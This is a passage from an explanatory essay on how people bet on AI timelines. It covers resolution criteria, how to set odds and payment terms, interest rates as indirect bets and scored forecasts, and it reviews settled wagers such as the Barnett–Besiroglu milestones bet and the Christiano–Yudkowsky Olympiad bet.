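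Employment would also respond late, because firms need time to reorganise. Human-level AI could exist for several years before the number of knowledge jobs began to fall. If AI then replaced half of them over ten years, the number would fall by about 6.7% a year, which would soon show up in national statistics. Recessions also destroy jobs, so a bet would need to compare knowledge jobs with occupations that AI affects less.

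Robotics is a poor test of the main claim because the definition of human-level AI used here does not require physical skill. An AI could do every desk job while the robots it controls still handled objects badly. Bets on robotics do suit people who disagree about how well learning carries over to the physical world. Ren and Khoja give a 75% chance that a team of robots will build a habitable house unaided by the end of 2033. If no team does, the cause could be motors, building costs or safety rules.

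Experts can judge qualities that no score measures, such as whether research is original. But they may have a stake in the answer, or may never have agreed on the question, as in September. A trader on Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refused to bet because "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased, would decide the outcome. Ren and Khoja reduce this problem by naming one mathematician, Daniel Litt, as the judge of their predictions about research mathematics, which works well unless he becomes unavailable.

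### A forecast that came to depend on one Atari game

The trader's market was based on a much-cited question at the forecasting site Metaculus, about the date on which "weakly general AI" becomes publicly known. In the early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges take for a person.
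- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

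The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three students in four score below the 75th percentile.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that the Atari game was the only test left to pass. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single model that can, for example, explain its exam answers and describe its progress in the game. A current model could probably pass all three tests, but companies disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to check that it stays within the limit of ten SAT exams.

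A specialised system could already play the game well, so the game alone was not the obstacle. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* describes an earlier program of this kind, which found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them, but could not have sat an exam. No developer appears to have published a run by a general model that satisfies the Atari condition, and in July 2026 Metaculus forecasters still gave a median date in 2028.

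Results in other games suggest that AI is close to meeting the condition. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's test in which the three-dimensional puzzle game was paused while Astra thought. Only about two of the 24 hours were spent playing. The word "equivalent" in the Metaculus text suggests that pauses would not count towards the 100 hours, but Manifold traders have argued over the same point in a market on unseen games. The Portal software also gave Astra the character's position, which a rule allowing only visual input would exclude.

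The question resolves only when all four conditions are met, so this forecast now depends largely on whether somebody runs and publishes a test on the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Someone who expects deep learning to stall well short of human-level AI can still expect a model to explore 24 rooms in that game, so the remaining condition, like the biped, doesn't separate the two views. Traders had noticed this earlier. One bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the demand for a unified system, and did not mention any limit on the technology.

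The question could also be resolved in unexpected ways. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the conditions is enough, even without a demonstration. Brockman's remark did not qualify because it mentioned none of the conditions. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which could be long before the vote. Anyone who bets on the Metaculus date should say in the contract what happens if that date turns out to be in the past.

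Metaculus also has a stronger question, but it may be too weak as well. A very small Manifold market gave a 76% chance that the system that met the question's conditions would not deserve to be called AGI.

### Published lists of events

Bettors don't have to invent every event themselves. Ren and Khoja, who expect AI to surpass almost all human intellectual work within a handful of years, published a long list in December 2025, with many questions adapted from Manifold. A selection:

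| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts geopolitical events better than most trained people | November 2026 | 60% |
| AI reliably spots a breach of the touch-move rule in videos of chess games | End of 2026 | 40% |
| Companies can take on AI "drop-in remote workers" like new employees | End of 2027 | 65% |
| A major breakthrough in continual learning | End of 2028 | 80% |
| AI essentially runs a firm with at least ten employees and $10 million in revenue | End of 2028 | 65% |
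| AI outperforms most mathematicians in every area of research | End of 2028 | 40% |
| World output doubles within four years | End of 2040 | 75% |

The remote worker is close to the definition of human-level AI, but Ren and Khoja would count one that a company uses only internally, which outsiders could not verify. The event on continual learning is easier to check. The system has to learn from its mistakes over several weeks and score at least eight out of ten on the memory part of a published definition of AGI. A sceptic who considers this ability the main obstacle would learn a lot from the result. But a breakthrough from an entirely new method would support an early date for human-level AI and count against the claim that deep learning with RL needs no new idea.

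Cotra's list for 2026 is useful because she has already graded part of it. In January she paired an easier task, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, with a harder one at about 20%, in each of five fields. She reviewed all ten on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
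| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
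| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

She had expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so AI was already near that total with more than four months left. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks favour AI.

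Even careful wording left room for judgment in the grading. AI systems had proved new theorems, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper alone, so she called the prediction beaten "in spirit". She used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that an agent had probably organised one without anyone documenting it. The target for Slay the Spire 2 also changed, from matching a top player in the January text to matching a player with 50 hours of practice in August, which is presumably easier.

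Cotra gave only one probability for each task, so a bettor who wants a likelihood ratio has to add the probability of success if progress stalls. For the olympiad problem, that probability would have been high, because even many sceptics expect RL to keep improving work that a program or a marking scheme can check. The wedding separates the two views better. Cotra expects agents' poor reliability and judgement to hurt them badly in a real project of that size. Someone who thinks RL mainly improves checkable work should expect that weakness to last for years, while someone who expects the gains to spread to other work should expect an agent to manage the caterers and the seating plan fairly soon.

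## Setting odds and arranging payment

The believer and the sceptic, who gave the event probabilities of 76% and 48%, still have to agree on stakes. Suppose each puts money into a pot and the winner takes it all. If the believer contributes a share c of the pot, both break even if the event's probability is c. The believer, who gives the event probability p, expects to gain p − c for each dollar in the pot, and the sceptic, who gives it probability q, expects to gain c − q. Both expect to gain if c is between q and p, here between 48% and 76%. At the midpoint, the believer puts in $62 of every $100, and each expects to gain $14.

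### What narrows the range

This range assumes that the loser pays. If there is a chance d that the loser does not, the highest share the believer should accept falls from p to

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p),

and the sceptic's lowest acceptable share rises in a similar way.

A third party can hold both stakes in escrow, which removes this risk but stops the money from earning anything. If it would otherwise have grown by a factor G, the believer needs p > cG and the sceptic needs 1 − q > (1 − c)G. Adding the two conditions gives

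p − q > G − 1.

The gap between the two parties' probabilities must therefore be larger than the return they give up. A 28-point gap barely justifies locking up money for five years if the return is 5% a year, and it isn't enough at 7% unless the escrow account invests the money.

| Arrangement | Lowest share the sceptic accepts | Highest share the believer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| No costs | 48% | 76% |
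| 10% risk that the loser does not pay | 51% | 74% |
| Two years in escrow, giving up 5% a year | 53% | 69% |
| Five years in escrow, giving up 5% a year | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| Each stakes half of their savings | 64% | 67% |

The last row assumes that losing half of one's savings is as bad as doubling them is good. With stakes of 1% of savings, the limits move by less than half a point. But small bets may not be worth the effort. If the expected gain is 14% of the pot, someone who values their time at $100 an hour and spends five hours on the terms needs a pot of about $3,600 to break even.

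A large bet from August 2026 shows how some people have dealt with these costs. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation will rise within a year to at least 15% above its earlier peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against this, so the break-even probability is 20%. Nobody locks up any money, and the parties rely on each other's reputations. They linked all amounts to consumer prices, because at 3% inflation an unadjusted $40,000 paid in early 2034 would buy only what $32,000 bought when they made the bet. They split the wager into three bets between pairs, so each winner has to collect from named individuals. Ho would owe $200,000 if he lost.

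### What accepted odds show about belief

MacAskill's own part of the bet is $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. If money were the only motive, these stakes would show that MacAskill's probability is above 20% and Moll's is below it, but not whether MacAskill's is 25% or 90%.

Even the 20% limit is approximate. MacAskill's side wins as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, whereas Moll can't collect until early 2034. If Moll expects any loss to come around 2031 and discounts future money at 5% a year, he should accept only if his probability is below about 18%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on how much good a donation could still do by then.

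Bettors also have a reason to conceal what they think. In an example from *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem thinks rain is 80% likely but gives a false figure to the formula that sets the stakes. As a result, he stakes $10 against Baani's $6. He could win almost $2 more than if he had been honest, and he still risks only $10. Anyone who sees the stakes learns only that Artem considers rain more than 62.5% likely.

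The stake may also be too small to show much about what the bettor believes. A commenter in an Econlib discussion (2010) guessed that an academic's reputation is worth considerably more than $100. If so, an academic's public prediction would already be a fairly strong sign of belief, even without money.

### When the winner has no use for the money

The 20:1 offer of 2018 raised a harder problem, because human-level AI might make money worthless to the person who had correctly predicted it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, looked for something else to bet. He had asked the same question in an earlier post, where he explained that he needed knowledge and help more than money. He now proposed three trades with people who expected AI to take longer:

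- He pays them now, and if they later come round to his view, they publicly admit that he was right and give him a platform.
- He pays for a recorded two-hour conversation about their reasons, with the right to a second one later.
- They spend a share of their working hours on projects of his choice for five years, and he then spends the same share on theirs for the rest of his life.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, would have accepted the first but thought he would give the credit anyway. Kokotajlo had already seen a worse flaw in it, since the other person decides whether Kokotajlo was right and has a reason to decide that he wasn't. Shah capped the price of the conversations at $4,000 but said he might talk for free. He refused to trade working hours because he expected to be 10 to 100 times less effective on research he did not believe in.

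These trades avoid the problem of worthless money, but they don't test the forecast very well, because a conversation can change someone's mind without any new evidence about AI.

Shpitser complained in 2018 that people who can't turn a belief into a bet with a checkable outcome have stopped being empiricists. That goes too far if it means a bet for money. Kokotajlo's difficulty was the payment, but he could still have named events and dates that would show whether he was wrong. The complaint is fair against someone who won't name any such event.

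### Paying the believer first

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, agreed on a bet that pays the believer in advance, while he can still use the money. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If either man dies, his heirs take over, but Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

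Extinction differs from human-level AI, but people can use the same arrangement for any event that might make later winnings useless. The believer receives the money upfront, while it is still useful, and repays it only if the prediction fails.

Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn used this arrangement for a larger sum. Grilo reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that he transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. That sum rises with US consumer prices from April 2024 to December 2027.

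Grilo assumed that shares would earn 5% a year after inflation, so money invested in them would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67 = 1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet. The contract promised him a factor of 2, so he needed to receive only 60% of the promised sum on average to match that return. He expected to receive 90%.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay the €20,000. His expected repayment was therefore about €10,000, the same as he received, so he would roughly break even before discounting. He wanted PauseAI to have money early and to show publicly that he meant what he said. In 2026 he made a second bet, described in Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Colbourn has less than four years to double Caplan's money, compared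 with almost 13 for Yudkowsky.

### The repayment both sides can accept

In an upfront-payment bet, the sceptic pays 1 now and receives R after T years if the predicted change has not come. A sceptic who could earn a return r elsewhere, and sees a total risk d of not being repaid, needs

R ≥ (1 + r)^T / (1 − d).

Over five years, with r = 7% and d = 5%, this is 1.403/0.95 = 1.48. The believer repays only if the change does not come, which has probability 1 − p. If the believer discounts future money at a rate i, the most they should agree to repay is

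R ≤ (1 + i)^T / (1 − p).

With i = 10% and p = 50%, the limit is 1.611/0.5 = 3.22. The two can therefore agree on any repayment between 1.48 and 3.22 times the original sum.

But the believer could also go to a bank. *Betting on bad futures* makes the point that taking out a loan is already a bet that the world will end soon, and issuing one is a bet that it won't. A five-year loan at 10% costs 1.61 times the sum borrowed, and after the end of the world nobody collects on that either. A believer who can borrow at 10% should refuse to repay more than 1.61, however sure they are:

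| Believer's probability of the change | Highest repayment without access to loans | Highest repayment if able to borrow at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 3.22 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 16.1 | 1.61 |

With a loan available, the range narrows to 1.48–1.61, and one can infer almost nothing about the believer's probability from the agreed figure. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Had he seen a 5% risk of not being repaid, he would have expected to gain only if his money could earn less than 5.1% a year elsewhere.

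A commenter under Grilo's post argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Doubling money in 3.67 years takes a return of 21% a year after inflation, far above most loan rates. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise and he could lose the collateral. If he had no access to loans and discounted at 10%, a factor of 2 would be worth accepting at any probability above 29%. He had stated a higher probability. The bet is consistent with that but can't confirm it, especially since he also wanted the publicity.

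The objection from borrowing is weaker for human-level AI than for extinction, because banks might survive and still expect repayment. Suppose money keeps a fraction v of its value after the change. The loan then costs the believer something in both cases, while the bet costs nothing if the change comes, so the limit on repayment becomes

1.61 × (1 − p + pv) / (1 − p).

At p = 50%, this is 1.61 if money becomes worthless, 2.01 if it keeps a quarter of its value, and 3.22 if it keeps its full value. Someone who expects human-level AI but an otherwise normal economy can sensibly pay more for a bet than for a loan.

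Repayment is also hard to secure. Some people offered to bet with Colbourn if he pledged a building, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. Escrow would defeat the purpose, because a believer who receives $10,000 and has to lock up $20,000 has less money to spend than before. Sceptics therefore have to rely on the believer's honour. Caplan remarks that he has never met anyone who expected doom and claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who thinks doom is 50% likely also sees a 50% chance of having to live with the debt.

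### Settling a long bet in stages

Upfront payment still leaves the sceptic waiting for years. Tamay Besiroglu, who joined Matthew Barnett in making and later conceding the bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, suggested a chain of shorter contracts in *Tamay's Shortform*. Two people bet on a distant event. After five years, each gives a trusted intermediary their current odds, and the intermediary announces both at once. Either person can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two reported odds has moved from the original odds. Each must also accept a new bet at the odds they reported, which is meant to make them report honestly. The process repeats every five years until the event is decided or they stop.

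Suppose the pot is $10,000 and the original break-even probability is 50%. Five years later the believer reports 80% and the sceptic 40%. The average is 60%, so the believer receives 10% of the pot, or $1,000.

By reporting 100% instead, the believer would raise the average to 70% and receive another $1,000. The sceptic could then demand a new bet at 100%, in which the believer pays full price for something they think is worth 80%. If the new pot were $5,000, the believer would expect to lose $1,000 on it, cancelling the gain from exaggerating. The believer would still profit from exaggerating if the new pot were smaller, but if it were larger they would profit from reporting too low a figure, because they would then get the new bet at a better price. The scheme therefore removes the incentive to misreport only if the follow-up bets are the right size.

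Another problem, which a commenter raised under Besiroglu's post, is that if the two people had believed 80% and 40% from the start, the believer would collect $1,000 even though nobody had learned anything. Setting the original odds at 60%, the average of their beliefs, would prevent this, but only if both were honest at the start. Another commenter preferred to look for events that would be decided sooner.

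### Shares and interest rates as indirect bets

A believer can also bet through financial markets, without finding an opponent or writing a contract. Shares in AI companies are the obvious choice. A commenter under *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* knew many investors who held them because they expected human-level AI soon. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the hypothesis that prices already reflect what investors know.) The shares pay off as expectations rise, so investors can sell before any upheaval. But a believer can be right about AI and still pick a company that loses to its rivals. After the October results, share prices fell because of spending rather than any newly found limit to the training method.

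Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates are a better guide. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so have people who expect to be dead. If they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest standard model, the real rate is approximately

r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no added risk, r is 3%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 13%. Growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for AI that transforms the economy, raises it to 31%.

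Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link between real interest rates and future growth with data from inflation-protected bonds. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In their original forum post of January 2023, they pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

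Anyone who believes the second can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 3%, its price falls by 25%, and the short seller keeps the difference, less the cost of borrowing the bond. Taking out a fixed-rate mortgage is a milder version of the same bet that also provides cash upfront.

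*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* objects mainly that this bet depends on what other people do. A well-informed investor can't move world interest rates by saving less. Tens of millions of savers would have to change their behaviour, early enough for the investor to spend the profit. If they noticed only a month before AGI arrived, the investor would have been right for years and gained almost nothing. The same post suggests that the historical link between growth and interest rates may come from both having declined over the same long period.

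Evidence from model releases also fits the theory poorly. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 releases by four leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would cost a short seller of the 30-year bond about 3%, so someone who correctly foresaw good news about AI could have lost money.

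In the standard model, those falls mean investors came to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Other models allow rates to fall while expected growth rises. In Caleb Maresca's model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate drops to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI might move wealth towards people who own risky assets, leaving the households that set the price of safe bonds with worse financial prospects. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

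US Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect on interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Because the direction of the effect is disputed, a position in bonds is a poor test of whether deep learning will reach human-level AI.

### Scored forecasts

People who can't agree on stakes can publish probabilities and score them afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score. For N events it is

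(1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Take the event to which the believer gave 76% and the sceptic 48%. If it happens, the believer scores (0.76 − 1)² = 0.058 and the sceptic 0.270. If it doesn't, they score 0.578 and 0.230. The believer can't expect to do better by reporting anything else:

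| Believer's reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a true belief of 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| 76% | 0.058 | 0.578 | 0.182 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.240 |

Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Artem could gain by giving a false figure because his formula was not strictly proper.

The Brier score can therefore distinguish between forecasters who would make the same bet. If a bet breaks even at a probability of 62%, two people who give the event probabilities of 76% and 99% would take the same side and win or lose the same amount. But if the event didn't happen, their Brier scores would be 0.578 and 0.980. A forecaster also needs no opponent, savings or arrangement for payment. The scores can be averaged over many events. If AI completes exactly four of Cotra's five easier tasks for 2026 and one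 of the five harder ones, her forecasts of 80% for each easier task and 20% for each harder one will have an average score of 0.16.

Someone can publish a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 without risking any money or changing how they save for a pension. Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing easy questions, so their scores are comparable only when they forecast the same events. A bet shows that someone was willing to risk a loss on a disputed question, and it gives their opponent a strong reason to look for gaps in the wording.

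Two people who bet can also record their probabilities for later scoring. They should keep these probabilities secret from each other until they have agreed on the odds, because either could use the other's number to demand better ones.

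## Bets that have been settled and what they showed

Between 2021 and 2025, several people who disagreed about AI made bets with each other, and most of those bets now have a winner. Optimists mostly won the bets about specific tests. Sceptics did better against sweeping claims, but few people who made such claims agreed to bet on them.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was much too high. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach at most one of them by 1 January 2026. They offered even odds, or 3:1 in their own favour for a deadline of 2030. A commenter, Tomás B., took the even bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet and staked $1,500 against their $500, which was worth taking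 only if he was more than 75% sure that AI would reach at least two milestones by then.

Barnett later criticised nearly every item on the list:

| Milestone | Barnett's later criticism | By the 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Average above 80% in 2023; every subject unclear |
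| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers | Training compute was doubling every six months | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests | Probably met |
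| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Others may have exaggerated how hard a gold is | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and empties a dishwasher at near-human speed | None; he still thought this one was right | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | The technology was already quite good, and the distance is not very long | Not met |

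Barnett began to have doubts within three months, when Google's Minerva model solved about half of the problems in the MATH dataset. He had relied on the dataset's reputation for difficulty and on a previous best score of only 6.9%. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many were simple. The 6.9% also came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old. He now put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those were the break-even probabilities, so he no longer expected to gain from either bet.

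Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Barnett wrote that he had not lost yet but probably would, and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in every subject, so AI may not have reached any of the milestones when he conceded.

In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the pair an 8% chance on the original terms. By then OpenAI had reported that its o1 model scored about 95% on MATH, and the Olympiad gold in July was a second milestone. The pair could still have disputed the loss, because the terms excluded any model that had seen the test problems in training, and researchers had found signs that this had happened with MATH.

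Barnett was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been. He could have predicted his loss by extending existing trends. For example, if training compute doubles every six months, it grows 128-fold in three and a half years, which he reckoned was easily enough to pass the $1 billion mark before the deadline.

The number of milestones also worked against him. Suppose each of the seven had a 25% chance, independently of the others. The chance of at most one success is then

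0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ = 44%,

so someone who thought every milestone unlikely should still have refused the even bet. If all seven depended on the same advance, the figure would be 75%. The real figure probably lay somewhere between, because five of the milestones depended on similar models and the other two on control of physical machines.

Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had changed his views substantially. After conceding the bet, he gave 2047 as his median year for AI to transform human life radically, compared with about 2070 before. But he did not adopt the view in the LessWrong post, which its author had retracted, and he still saw a large gap between high benchmark scores and large economic effects. The simulated robot test of November 2026 supports him so far, since language models hardly managed to load a dishwasher.

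### Pictures and exam papers

Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor bet $100 in June 2022 on whether image generators would learn to compose scenes. Generators at the time could draw a fox and an astronaut but often got the relations wrong, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Vitor thought this revealed a lack of understanding that bigger models would not fix. They agreed on five descriptions, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could get at least three of the five right in every detail, with ten images allowed for each.

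Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the pictures did not match the descriptions closely enough. He had also replaced the people with robots, because Imagen's operators did not let it draw people. He withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes correctly, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander.

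The terms required much less than reliable composition. A model that gets each scene right in one image out of ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five descriptions. GPT-4o did far better than that. Some readers wondered whether OpenAI had trained it on the published descriptions, but Alexander found that models did about as well on new ones of similar difficulty. They still failed on a longer description with more objects, and they kept drawing clocks that showed ten past ten whatever time the user asked for. Vitor was wrong about these scenes, but the result does not show that the models can handle any number of relations.

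The odds in Bryan Caplan's bet with Barnett shifted just as quickly. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had got a D on his economics midterm, Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Barnett, who was losing his other bet by underestimating AI, bet that one would. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, to Caplan's surprise. One exam did not settle the bet, but the jump from D to A with nearly six years left made Barnett the strong favourite.

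### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2021 about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano recorded their forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests would win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure.

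Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Otherwise, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky could therefore win even though he also thought gold was unlikely.

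The wording led to disputes as the deadline approached. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", but the recorded forecast required an AI built before the contest. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now counted. He posted rules on Manifold that allowed 4.5 hours for each day's problems, gave no partial credit and barred companies from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

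In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six IMO problems. Official IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. OpenAI had not entered the contest and used three former medallists as graders, so only Google's score was officially certified (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

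The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), warned that such scores depend heavily on the conditions. A student given days to work, or a team that submitted only its best attempt, would also do better. DeepMind had given its model general hints and worked solutions to earlier problems. Christiano still confirmed that the prediction had come true, and Manifold lists the question as resolved on 9 December.

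AI did not solve the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025, an event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance. His rule for choosing the hardest problem normally picked problem 6, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which the systems had not solved. They had also taken up to three days on some problems, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and neither company's model solved it. AI solved the hardest problem at the next Olympiad, one year too late for the forecast.

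The medal depended partly on which problems the organisers chose. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, gives a cutoff of 29 for 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a difficulty scale on which the five problems solved in 2025 rated between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one rated 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 40, so the 2025 contest added little evidence about how well AI handles problems between easy and extremely hard. Epoch AI was more impressed that the models wrote five complete proofs without a gap in a single submission. No program was available to check proofs in ordinary language, so this result bears on whether RL can improve work that can't be checked automatically, which the bet did not cover.

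Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained on Manifold what he had misjudged. In 2021 he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then moved towards 8% after looking at problems and medal cutoffs. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and had kept his final number too low because he wanted to stay consistent. He had also expected any gold to come from a traditional theorem prover in an easy year, rather than from a language model. But he said progress in mathematics had also been fast, near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

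Christiano had said in 2022 how an AI winning gold would affect his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He planned a smaller change if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. Few bettors say in advance how a result would change their beliefs. Because Christiano did, we can learn far more about his views from the bet than from the result alone.

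### An offer that Elon Musk did not accept

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the sum to $10 million. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus asked Musk whether he would take the bet. Musk does not appear to have accepted.

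Marcus would almost certainly have won. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of its researchers' longer tasks in October 2026, so AI had not overtaken every person by the end of 2025. But the two men never wrote down a test of being "smarter". If Musk thought he was 60% likely to win, his expected gain from an even bet of $10 million was $2 million. His silence is therefore evidence that he was less confident than he sounded, though only weak evidence, because $2 million means little to him and losing publicly could have embarrassed him.

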